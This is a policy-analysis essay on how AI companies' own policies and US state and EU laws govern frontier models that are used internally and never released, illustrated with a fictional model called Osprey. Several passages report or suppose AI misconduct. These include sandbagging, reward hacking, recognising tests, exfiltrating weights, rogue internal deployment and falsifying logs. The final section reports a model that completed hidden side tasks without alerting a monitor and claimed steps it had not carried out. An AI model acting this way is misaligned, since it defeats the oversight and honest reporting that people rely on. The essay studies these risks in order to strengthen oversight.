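Anthropic must automatically include any internal model that it is deploying for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". This criterion is useful because it depends on what the model is doing, not on a forecast of what might go wrong, but it is hard to meet. In the earlier example of a fictional company, one researcher's agent could launch training runs on an untested checkpoint. A single agent is hardly large-scale, and if the researcher approved its plan each morning, it would not be fully autonomous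 either. The company could leave the model out unless somebody judged its risks to be significantly greater than those already reported.

The clause compares each new internal model with models Anthropic has already reported on, so the company can't excuse a new model on the grounds that it is only slightly riskier than the previous one. This safeguard depends on staff comparing the new model with those reported models rather than with the most recent internal model, which they will usually know better.

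### The missing trigger for biology

Anthropic promises a separate risk analysis for any public model that is significantly more capable in chemical and biological weapons, high-stakes misalignment, or automated research than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. For internal models, the promise covers only high-stakes misalignment and automated research.

A specialised internal model could therefore be much better at designing dangerous pathogens than anything Anthropic has released and still not trigger a risk report, as long as its sabotage risk and research abilities were no more worrying. If the model came into scope for another reason, the report would have to examine the pathogen risk too, because it must address all of the policy's main threats for each model it covers.

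In the changelog for version 2.2, Anthropic gave a partial reason for treating insiders differently. It said that its main biological threat involved many people getting access to unguarded models, and that the few employees who might be able to steal one did not change the risk much. This is plausible if "internal" means a few hundred researchers, but much less so if it includes the tens of thousands of contractors who rate Anthropic's models. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026.

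The omission has also become more important. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. If staff keep using new models during the pause, the rules for public releases will not cover those models. Only the internal clause can, and it has no trigger for biology.

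### How long a model can wait

Anthropic published its second risk report on 14 August 2026, with a coverage date of 15 July, so the report did not cover a model that staff first used on 16 July. Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months, so the next one was due between 14 November 2026 and 14 February 2027. By then, the model would have been in use for about four to seven months.

Anthropic also promises an update between reports, within 30 days of determining that an internal model's risks significantly exceed those of every model it has publicly analysed. The 30 days start at that determination, even if staff started using the model earlier. If the next report comes out on the last possible day, the deadlines for the model of 16 July are as follows.

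| Anthropic makes the determination | Analysis due | Time since first use |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July 2026 | 15 August 2026 | 30 days |
| 1 October 2026 | 31 October 2026 | 107 days |
| 15 January 2027 | 14 February 2027 | 213 days |
| Never | No deadline | No limit |

The full seven months is possible only if Anthropic takes until mid-January to decide that the model is significantly riskier. This could happen innocently, since staff may need months of ordinary work to notice how good a model is at research, or its risks may grow as they give it more permissions. The last row is more troubling than the seven months, because a model that Anthropic never judges to be significantly riskier does not have to appear in the next report either, however long staff have been using it, unless it falls under the rule about autonomous research.

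The test for issuing an update between reports is also stricter. Anthropic decides whether to include a model in a report by comparing it with models in earlier risk reports, but decides whether to issue an update by comparing it with every model whose risks it has analysed publicly, including in system cards. If Anthropic published a system card for a strong public model in September, an equally risky internal model might no longer require an update, although it could still belong in the next full report.

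A model could be introduced and retired between two reports. For example, if staff retired the model of 16 July on 10 January, it would not be in use on a coverage date of 15 January. Anthropic promises to look back at decisions to deploy "in-scope models" internally if no report would otherwise cover those decisions. The wording is a little circular, because Anthropic defines an in-scope model as one in use on the coverage date, but the intention to include models retired before that date is fairly clear.

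Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July 2026 so that staff could write a thorough report without adding very recent changes at short notice. Commenting on the August report, thezvi thought that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seemed like quite a while. The delay would matter less if the update rule started at a model's first use, because the periodic report would then not be the main protection for a model that arrived just after the coverage date.

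### How Model 2 came to be assessed

In the August report, Anthropic analysed Model 2, the exploratory model it does not intend to release, alongside Mythos 5, its strongest released model at the time. Model 2 was in use by the coverage date. Anthropic can include a model voluntarily, so including one does not by itself prove that the company judged its risks to be significantly greater.

Anthropic said its staff used both models "heavily" for work such as coding and agentic tasks, and that Model 2 was a "noticeable improvement" for many of these, Axios reported. If Anthropic had analyzed models only when it released them, staff would have been doing this work with no public account of Model 2.

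Whether Model 2 was *significantly* riskier depends on the measure and on which model it is compared with. Its lead over Mythos 5 was small on the general ability index but large on the test of whether it could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers. On the second test, thezvi notes that the older Claude Mythos Preview had scored 54.8%, so Model 2 beat Anthropic's best previous result by only 8 points. A company could use the general index to make a respectable case for leaving such a model out, and Anthropic deserves some credit for not doing so.

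On misalignment, Anthropic argued that the covered models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known faults was low, and that a severe fault affecting the models' behaviour generally was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If there were such a fault, however, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Its case therefore rests mainly on the belief that no such fault exists. Anthropic raised its overall estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

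METR checked the report's section on automated research, with access to a private version of the report and a good deal of other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The internal clause relies on the kind of judgement METR disputed here, about where a model stands relative to a threshold.

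### Whether Mythos Preview met the policy

Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview is harder to defend, though the case against it is not conclusive either. METR noted that the February 2026 risk report, the first under version 3.0 of the company's policy, did not apply to this stronger model.

Anthropic later published a separate risk report on Mythos Preview. It described the model as apparently the best-aligned it had released to date, so the report came out no earlier than the model did. But Anthropic says its staff were already using Mythos Preview widely late in its development. For some period, then, staff were relying on a model stronger than any in the February report, and no public risk analysis covered it.

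A critic can reasonably argue that a commitment on internal models should prevent this, because if the company publishes the analysis only when it releases the model, the commitment adds little to a rule that covers only releases.

Anthropic's best answer is that it wrote a separate report instead of waiting for the next periodic one. The report examined dangers that arise from internal use, including a model that copies its own weights out of the company and a "persistent rogue internal deployment", in which a model keeps running inside the company without authorisation. It was also consistent with Anthropic's promise, made when it launched Opus 4.5, to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. That promise set no deadline measured from first use.

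*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi, recounts the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism of Anthropic. Among other complaints, Calvin said the company's separate framework for legal compliance contained no binding provisions on internal deployments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied to the broader criticism by citing the delay of Mythos as one of the company's costly decisions in favour of safety. Delaying a release protects the public from misuse by customers, but it is a weak reply on internal use, because a longer delay lengthens the period when only staff have the model.

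Whether Anthropic violated the exact terms of its policy depends on what the policy required at the time and when the company reached its conclusion about the model's risks. Anthropic refined the rules on separate updates in May 2026, so judging earlier conduct by the July wording would be unfair. Even under the July wording, an outsider would need to know when Anthropic reached its conclusion, not just when it first used the model, and Anthropic does not promise to publish that date. It does promise to commission an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures, and the reviewer should ask for the date.

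### Judgement or numbers

The argument for judgement is that fixed triggers measure the wrong things. The old factor of four might well have missed Model 2, and the six-month limit would have caught it only once the six months were up. People who work with a model every day can notice that it has become much more useful long before the change shows up in a combined test score. Fixed intervals also take up evaluators' time even when nothing has changed, as Anthropic's experience with its three-month rule suggests.

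However, the company judges whether its own model is risky enough to count, and it has an incentive to say no, because a yes brings a deadline, more work and unwelcome publicity. An honest but busy officer can still put off a difficult decision, and under version 3.4 the time limit does not start while they delay. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, welcomed the risk reports for making the company more transparent but noted that they still relied largely on self-reporting.

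Anthropic's threshold for automated research is partly numerical, but applying it still takes judgement. The company must observe or expect AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is automating the research. If a normal year brings a ninefold gain in effective compute, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Somebody still has to decide what the normal rate is, and how much of a gain comes from AI and how much from extra staff and computing. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold does not count as crossed if AI is doing a great deal to speed up the work but overall progress is steady or slowing because of other factors.

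On 9 November 2026, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the company's most serious research threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is going. But the company can meet the threshold because of models it has not built yet, even if no existing model meets it, so the company-level finding is little help in deciding whether a particular internal model is in scope.

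Numbers are much more useful for deciding when someone must make a judgement. The date staff first used a model for real work is a fact that a good register will record. From that date, a company could provisionally put every new internal model in scope for all the risks it tracks, and give a named person 30 days either to publish an analysis or to record why the model adds nothing significant to the last one. It could repeat this review after a set time, or whenever a model beats the last reported one by a set margin on any single relevant test, so that averaging across tests would not hide the gains of a specialised model like Model 2.

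Most of these decisions would be quick, because most internal models are minor variants. The company would have to decide about the model of 16 July by 15 August, even if it decided that the model did not matter. It would still be judging its own models, and could judge them badly, but a missed decision would appear as an overdue entry.

Amodei now favours a duty that starts earlier. In the essay announcing Anthropic's pause, he proposed a law requiring companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security before they train a new frontier model or deploy it internally, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic's August risk report already describes a review before internal deployment. Under version 3.4, though, the company has promised to publish an analysis of an internal model only after it decides that the model is significantly riskier than those it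 has already reported.

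## What the law requires for models that are never released

Three US states and the European Union have passed laws that could apply to a model no outsider ever uses. These laws are harder to change than the rules companies wrote for their own internal models, which the companies can rewrite themselves.

Osprey is a fictional model that its company trained with 2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, twice the threshold in the state laws. The company has revenue of $4 billion a year and is based in San Francisco, with small engineering teams in New York, Chicago and Paris. From 1 February to 31 October 2027, engineers in all four cities use Osprey to write the code that trains the company's next model. The company then retires Osprey.

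All three state laws cover Osprey. Unless something goes badly wrong, they require the company to give officials at most a confidential summary of Osprey's risks, and they give officials no power to halt its use on the grounds that it is dangerous. The EU's rules would require more if they apply, but nobody has tested whether they do.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment, bill S. 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), replaced the Act's whole text, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety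 Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), on 6 July 2026 (Shumaker, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026).

| | Does it cover Osprey? | What must the company assess? | Who hears about it, and when? | What can officials enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Catastrophic risk from internal use, by the company's own published method | Office of Emergency Services: a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets; critical incidents within 15 days | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
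| New York, RAISE Act | Yes, if it operates partly in New York | The same | An office in the Department of Financial Services: a summary every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts; critical incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, but some duties start only in 2028 | The same, from 2028 | The state's emergency management agency: a summary on much the same terms as New York's; critical incidents within 72 hours, also to the attorney general | The same amounts as New York |
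| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Arguably | Systemic risk throughout the model's life | EU regulators: a general safety framework and reports of serious incidents, and perhaps a detailed report on the model | Requests for documents, and fines |

### Which models and risks the state laws cover

The three state laws share most of their wording. They apply to a "frontier model", a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and they put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Later training counts towards the total. If a company trained a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then used another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, the laws would cover the model because the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶. This helps the laws cover internal models, which companies may keep training for months. But the definition doesn't clearly count the computation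 used to train a teacher model, so a small distilled model that grades Osprey's answers could fall outside all three laws.

The company has to consider "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. In that incident, a frontier model must do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
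- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition covers risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as from deploying it. It includes biological weapons, which Anthropic's own trigger for internal models omits, but it has no category for automated research. If Osprey greatly sped up AI research, that alone would not be a catastrophic risk under state law, although Anthropic's policy treats it as a danger. The EU's Code of Practice does list the ability to automate AI research among its sources of systemic risk, as Matteo Pistillo points out in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*.

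### What "deploy" leaves out

All three state laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A large developer must publish a transparency report, with summaries of its risk assessments, by the day it deploys a new model. The company never deploys Osprey, so it doesn't have to publish this report for it. It does have to publish a frontier AI framework, the legal name for a frontier safety policy. The public can therefore read how the company handles internal models in general, but not what it found out about Osprey.

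Giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate a model doesn't count as deployment either. Outside evaluators can test Osprey, and thousands of contractors can rate its answers, without triggering a public report. The Illinois General Assembly added "researching" to this exception, so the company could probably share Osprey with a university laboratory too. None of the three laws defines "third party", so it's unclear whether a sister company would count as one.

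### "Use it extensively internally"

The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The laws don't define "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that it could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how closely they connect it to other systems, or how heavily they rely on its output.

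Gradual adoption can also make it hard to find a decision to review. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* quotes Anthropic's account of giving staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during late training, with "increasingly broad uptake as time went on". If Osprey spread through its company this way, managers could honestly disagree about when its use became extensive.

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper found three gaps in AI laws and proposals: unclear scope, assessment at fixed points, and regulators' lack of information. They describe "extensive" use as the threshold that triggers regulatory obligations, but in the enacted texts the word applies only to the review that goes with a decision. Under a separate clause, the framework must cover catastrophic risk from *any* internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The duty to send summaries also covers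 any internal use. The company therefore can't avoid these two duties by arguing that only a few engineers use Osprey.

A more serious weakness is that the laws largely let the company decide what an assessment involves, though it must send a summary of "any assessment" it makes. Before the California bill passed, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed that the bill set no particular standards for disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company that breaks its own framework violates the law in all three states (the rule behind a complaint about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex), so one that promises to test every internal model before use has to do so, while one that promises only a general yearly review has much less to comply with. This gives companies an incentive to make vague promises.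 New York's wording is a little better because it requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the company handles each subject.

The laws don't require the summary to name individual models either. If the company assesses all its internal models together, an official could read the result without learning that Osprey exists.

### New York's border and Illinois's calendar

The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York State. Osprey is probably covered because engineers in New York use it, although the company might argue that a model operates where its servers are. If the New York team lost access and the company did the rest of the work elsewhere, the Act would not apply.

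The company must also file a disclosure statement with the New York office before it operates a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It doesn't list models, so the company would file the same statement without Osprey. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

Illinois requires a similar statement from 1 January 2027. Its requirements for a framework and a yearly independent audit begin on 1 January 2028, two months after the company retires Osprey. The start date for the internal-use summaries is less clear, because that subsection doesn't give one. The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, gives 1 January 2027 for the Act as a whole and 2028 for "transparency reporting". The more natural reading is that the company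 must provide summaries during Osprey's nine months. But the company could argue that a duty to summarise assessments makes little sense before the state requires a framework for making them.

### The EU argument

The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Whether they cover Osprey depends on two terms. A company *places* a model or system *on the market* when it first supplies it on the EU market. It *puts* a system *into service* when it supplies it for first use, and the Act's definition includes supply "for own use". The difficulty is that the Act covers AI systems in either case but mentions general-purpose models only in connection with the market. The argument for including Osprey gets round this by looking at how people use it:

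1. Osprey's weights alone are a general-purpose model. The company has kept them to itself, so it has not obviously placed them on the market.
2. Engineers connect Osprey to the company's code and give it tools and permissions, which makes it part of an AI system.
3. When the Paris team starts work with that system, the company has put it into service for its own use.
4. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, treats a model as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system that it puts into service. Osprey therefore comes under the rules for models.

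Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models that do operational work, because using one nearly always involves building a system around it. The last step of the argument is the easiest to challenge, because a recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create duties by itself. Recital 97 also makes an exception for some purely internal uses, though apparently not for models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models.

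Kwon and Casper describe key boundaries of the Act's scope as untested, and in May 2026 Pistillo still called it an open question whether the Act covers internal deployment. Pistillo also examines two other ways the Act could apply, through users based in the EU and through output used there. These could matter if the company closed its Paris office but kept using Osprey's code in Europe.

If the argument succeeds, a company that has signed the Code of Practice must assess and reduce systemic risks along the "entire model lifecycle". It has some freedom in how it does this, because signatories set their own risk tiers and acceptable level of risk. Kwon and Casper warn that a company could describe its internal environment as safer and apply weaker safeguards there.

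They also say that regulators would not receive a detailed Model Report on an internal model, because the Code requires one only when a company places a model on the market. But if building Osprey into a system counts as placing it on the market, as they argue, the company should arguably have to provide the report too. A court that accepted their argument would have to decide whether it applied to the whole Code or only to some of its duties.

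The fines are much larger than in the US. Providers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue, which would be $120 million for Osprey's company. The largest California penalty for one violation is $1 million, or 0.025% of the company's revenue.

### When research is exempt

Calling Osprey a research tool would not help the company in the three states, because none of their laws has a general exemption for a company's own research. New York exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, along with Empire AI, a public research consortium.

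The EU AI Act has two exemptions. One, Article 2(8), covers research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. If using Osprey in-house counts as putting it into service, this exemption ends on 1 February, when the engineers start relying on Osprey. If it doesn't, the company could describe all nine months as development.

Article 2(6) exempts systems that a company developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper read the exemption as meant for systems like "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it. They argue that speeding up commercial model development is product work and should not qualify. This seems right for Osprey, a general-purpose model used to help make the company's next one. The company's lawyers would presumably reply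 that writing training code is research and development at an AI company.

### Three months between summaries

A quarterly summary can be out of date when it arrives. Suppose the company assesses Osprey in January 2027 and sends its summary on 31 March. In April it trains Osprey further on its private code, and in May it lets Osprey start training runs without a person's approval. The next summary isn't due until 30 June, weeks after Osprey got the new permission.

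Kwon and Casper describe the state laws as combining fixed dates with triggers that companies define for themselves. A company's framework must explain how it decides that it has modified a model enough to require disclosure, and they object that the company could call each small change immaterial. In the enacted texts, though, this clause applies only to the public transparency report, which a company must publish only when it deploys a model. The gap for internal models is therefore wider than Kwon and Casper describe, because no change to Osprey, however large, would trigger a disclosure between summaries.

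The interval can also be longer than three months. California lets a company set "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the Office of Emergency Services in writing. If the company chose to report every 31 December, the office would first hear about Osprey 333 days after engineers started using it and two months after they stopped. A yearly schedule may not be reasonable, but the law doesn't require the office's approval. New York requires approval of the schedule, and Illinois probably does too, although the words "agreed upon by the Agency" could apply only to later updates.

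The EU's Code is a better fit for a model that keeps changing. It calls for new evaluations after certain changes in computing or in what a model can do with its surroundings, and it lists access to more tools as a reason to update a Model Report. Osprey's new permission in May might well count as such a change. The company still makes the judgement, because it has to reassess only when it has reasonable grounds to believe the change has "materially undermined" its earlier safety case.

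State law sets deadlines for reporting a "critical safety incident". In most cases, an incident qualifies only if somebody has already been harmed. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If staff discovered on 10 May that Osprey had falsified a log to hide a change it made to the training code, and judged that this met the standard, the company would have until 13 May to tell New York and Illinois and until 25 May to tell California.

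If someone stole Osprey's weights in June, the company would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident in any of the three states unless it led to death, injury or a catastrophe. The company would still have to explain in its framework how it protects unreleased weights. According to Kwon and Casper, the EU's Code requires signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches even if they never release the model.

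### What regulators can find out

The remaining gap Kwon and Casper identify is that regulators can't find out for themselves which internal models exist, what those models can do or how staff use them. Customers, journalists and independent researchers may notice a fault in a public product, but nobody outside the company sees an internal model like Osprey.

They also describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs information to show that it has authority over a company, but needs that authority to get the information. This is less worrying for the state laws, because few companies with more than $500 million in revenue train models on this scale, and they should not be hard to find. Finding the models is harder, and the disclosure statements in New York and Illinois don't help with that.

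SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to demand the evaluation data behind a summary or to inspect the company. The office can't sue either, since only the attorney general can. Kwon and Casper say that California lets agencies pass reports to one another, but the clause covers only incident and whistleblower reports, not internal-use summaries. The office would therefore have no express authority to forward a troubling summary about Osprey to the attorney general. New York's office can forward summaries and must consider sending them to the attorney general.

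New York's office can also make rules to carry out the Act and may consider additional reporting requirements. It could therefore define "extensively", or require each summary to name the models it covers, without new legislation. Kwon and Casper were right that the law as written has no independent check on what companies report, but the office has considerable power to improve on it.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give the auditor all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what they publish. In July 2026, this was the only AI law in the US with such a requirement, according to DLA Piper (2026). If the company kept Osprey into 2028, the auditor could compare the summaries with the assessments behind them. But the auditor assesses compliance with the law, so a company that carefully followed a weak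 framework could pass. The agency and the attorney general see only a redacted report.

California and Illinois protect employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger. An ordinary engineer who notices something odd in Osprey's code isn't in that group, although California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, a regrettable omission in a law about internal use, where staff may be the only people who know that something is wrong.

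### A federal bill with the opposite weakness

Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, the day California's governor signed SB 53. The Senate referred the Act to its commerce committee, and it was still a proposal when Kwon and Casper analysed it in January 2026.

The bill would let the Department of Energy ask developers for code, training data and model weights, which is far more than any state receives. It would also direct evaluators to look for scheming and loss of control, which are among the main worries about internal models. Osprey's developer would arguably have to take part, because the bill applies to anyone developing advanced AI for use in interstate or foreign commerce.

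But the bill would enforce participation by banning companies that don't comply from deploying models, and it defines deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody. The ban would not deter a company that never intends to release its model. Kwon and Casper conclude that such a company could break the rule for years, and that the government would probably learn of it only from a whistleblower or an eventual release.

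Neither the bill nor the state laws are much use alone, but they could make up for each other's weaknesses. If a state summary named Osprey, officials would know which model to ask about, and they could use the federal power to see the evidence.

DLA Piper describes a bipartisan discussion draft of a "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. A federal law of that sort might let companies covered by the Illinois Act stop sending internal-use summaries. Illinois must designate federal rules that match its own on incident reports and audits, and a company that opts to follow them counts as complying with the whole Act, even if those rules don't require the summaries. Under the equivalent clauses in California and New York, federal rules can replace only the duty to report incidents.

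### How much room to leave for research

There is a good case for regulating research lightly. Evaluators have to run a model to test it, so a law can't sensibly treat every run as deployment. Safety researchers also need to build models that misbehave to learn how to detect misbehavior. Kwon and Casper accept that badly designed rules could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments.

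The argument against a research exemption is that AI companies use some of their most powerful internal models to do research. An exemption for anything a company calls research would cover Osprey, and it would give the company a reason to call everything else research too.

Kwon and Casper suggest defining the duty by what a system does. The duty could apply if the organisation relies on the system's work, if the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, or if it runs with reduced safeguards. Osprey would qualify on the first condition alone, while a model organism that nobody relied on, kept in a sealed environment, could be exempt. But regulators would depend on the company to describe the system truthfully. Kwon and Casper also suggest a limit on the total computing spent on running a model, which is easier to verify but follows risk less closely, as does a count of users.

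The rule about function is better than the computing limit, although it is hard to check. A company that lies about what Osprey does can at least be caught through its own access logs. A poorly chosen computing limit would let dangerous models through even if every company were honest.

### How much to keep confidential

All three states exempt internal-use summaries from public records laws. The California Legislature justified its exemption by saying that the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. A frank account of how Osprey might evade monitoring would be useful to someone who wanted to steal or misuse the model. Kwon and Casper add that companies have real trade secrets, and that a government's spies might be especially interested in models that a rival keeps for itself. A company is also more likely to admit a weakness if only one office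 will read about it.

As a result, outsiders can't tell whether the system works. California will publish yearly reports on incidents and whistleblowing but doesn't have to publish anything about the summaries, even how many it received. New York and Illinois can include in their reports any information they consider relevant to the safety of these models, so they could release such figures.

These reasons justify keeping the information from the public and competitors, but they are much weaker reasons for giving the regulator only a summary. In the US, nuclear inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and drug companies submit detailed trial protocols before they test a drug on people. Kwon and Casper cite these cases, along with banking, as evidence that regulators can check sensitive information without publishing it. They acknowledge that this requires secure facilities and expert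 staff. A state emergency office may currently have neither, and a leak of Osprey's full evaluation results would do more harm than a leak of a two-page summary.

As a less demanding first step, a state could require each summary to list every frontier model in internal use, with the date staff first used it, the date of its last evaluation and any major change since. Charnock and colleagues have proposed much fuller reports, but a company that keeps a good register of its models could produce this list in an afternoon. If California required the list every quarter, its officials would know about Osprey by 31 March 2027, with seven months of use still to come.

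## Testing before first internal use, and when to test again

The laws and most company policies leave a company free to choose when it tests an internal model. A company that wants to evaluate every model before anyone relies on it has to start planning before training begins, because the more thorough tests take longer than staff will want to wait. Under such a plan, the company forecasts which training runs need close attention, runs quick automated tests on checkpoints, and runs fuller tests before employees get access. It then widens access in stages and tests again when something important changes.

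### Choosing which training runs to watch

The Frontier Model Forum's report *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes how some of the AI developers in this industry group choose which models to assess fully. A model trained with less than a set amount of compute doesn't need the full assessment unless it has an unusual speciality, such as training mainly on biological sequences. Research and assessment teams then review the planned training runs together. They pay more attention to a run if it needs a lot of compute, if it includes a new method that uses compute more efficiently, or if the company plans a major launch in its most capable product line.

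Whether a company plans to launch a model is a poor criterion for deciding whether to test it before internal use. Anthropic never intended to launch Model 2, yet that model beat all its predecessors on the test of whether a model could substitute for the company's researchers. A better criterion would be whether staff are likely to use the model for research or on the company's own systems. A compute threshold can also miss a small model distilled from a strong one, or a modest training run that engineers extend partway through. Where plans might change, the Forum's approach is to assess the model anyway.

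A good forecast gives the company time to book evaluators and decide how tightly to restrict the model when it first runs. If the assessment team expects a large jump, it can also recommend closer monitoring or changes to the training data.

### Cheap tests on checkpoints

During training, evaluators can run automated tests on successive checkpoints to see whether the model is improving faster than they forecast. One measure is perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. If perplexity falls on virology papers, the model is probably learning virology. Evaluators can also use ordinary benchmarks in biology, coding or general science. Some developers give partial credit on hard tasks, because a model that goes from completing two steps out of ten to completing six has improved a lot, even if it still fails the task.

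The Frontier Model Forum says that developers can finish automated comparisons of this kind within days. These comparisons are good for noticing that a new model is far more capable than earlier ones, but much less useful for finding out what it can do. An early checkpoint may do badly on a benchmark because nobody has yet trained it to answer questions. The Forum also treats an unexpectedly low score as a reason to investigate, since the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Benchmarks also miss abilities that nobody thought to test. If a new model can operate a computer and its predecessor couldn't, their scores on a biology quiz won't show the difference.

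Bad behaviour during training is also hard to interpret. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says the company tracks signs of misalignment from one training step to the next and uses them to decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. Anthropic saw some reward hacking while training Claude Mythos Preview, where the model scored well without doing the task properly. Staff were somewhat worried but could not tell how the behaviour would carry over to real work.

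### Fuller tests before employees get access

Before employees get access, evaluators need to find out what the model can do when somebody tries hard. They can run a bottleneck assessment, which tests the model for a skill that experts think attackers lack. For example, they might compare the model with medical professionals at troubleshooting laboratory work on viruses. They can also simulate a large part of an attack in safe form, with some novices using the model and others working without it. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a bottleneck assessment takes a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the early results are worrying. Simulations need so many people and so much preparation that the Forum doubts developers can run them for every model.

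Weak elicitation can make any of these tests understate what a model can do. The Forum recommends matching the effort to what a realistic adversary could manage, which may mean testing a variant that rarely refuses, training it further on the dangerous skill, giving it tools, or letting it reason for longer. The adversary for a public chatbot might be a stranger who has read about a trick for getting round refusals, while for an internal model it might be an engineer who can fine-tune the weights and has more computing power than most customers. A company that reuses its release tests on an internal model will probably not try hard enough to match what such an engineer could do.

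The Forum argues that developers can wait until closer to public release to address misuse by people with few resources, because it becomes a serious risk only when a model is widely available. It puts more emphasis on testing early for autonomy, deception, and abilities that would be especially dangerous if a sophisticated adversary used them. This order is sensible for internal use as well, but it sets no deadline for the misuse tests if the company never releases the model. The company could instead set a date, such as 30 days after first use or the day before the first contractor gets access, whichever comes first.

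### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity during its main behavioural tests and found evidence that the model was privately considering this possibility in about 29% of transcripts. Anthropic considered this rate low enough, given its other evidence, to trust its overall assessment of the model. It had not used this method on earlier models, so the figure can't show whether the problem is getting worse.

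OpenAI found that models that often reason about the test itself, which it calls metagaming, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. One would expect the reverse if models behaved well only when they thought someone was watching. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. The scores were therefore useful for ranking models but misleading about how often a model would misbehave, which a company also needs to know when deciding whether to give the model to its staff.

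Evaluators can make a test harder to recognise by basing it on real work. OpenAI takes conversations from actual use and has a new model continue from the same point, while another language model simulates any tool responses. If those responses are inconsistent, the new model may still recognise the test. OpenAI warns that a test that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look obviously artificial to the next, so evaluators have to keep checking old tests against what models do in real use.

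### Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview

Anthropic used to let staff start using a new checkpoint once tests during training suggested that it was ready. Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable, and Anthropic worried that the model might damage the company's systems. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review of the model, the first such review it had held before wide internal use.

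During the review, only a small testing group could use the model, and nobody could use it in tools such as Claude Code, where it would act on a computer by itself. Staff from alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and security ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. Among other things, they:

- ran a smaller version of the usual automated audit, and tested a version of the model that they had altered to suppress its awareness of tests;
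- checked whether it was sandbagging on tests for dangerous capabilities;
- measured how well it could evade safeguards, and how much reasoning it could do without writing anything down;
- replayed a week of real coding requests from staff;
- had security specialists try to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most sensitive encryption keys.

The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The model refused to steal weights or keys, even under pressure. But it was meaningfully better than its predecessor at completing a hidden side task without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes reported steps it had not carried out. Research leaders reviewed the findings and lifted the block, and staff got the first version on 24 February 2026.

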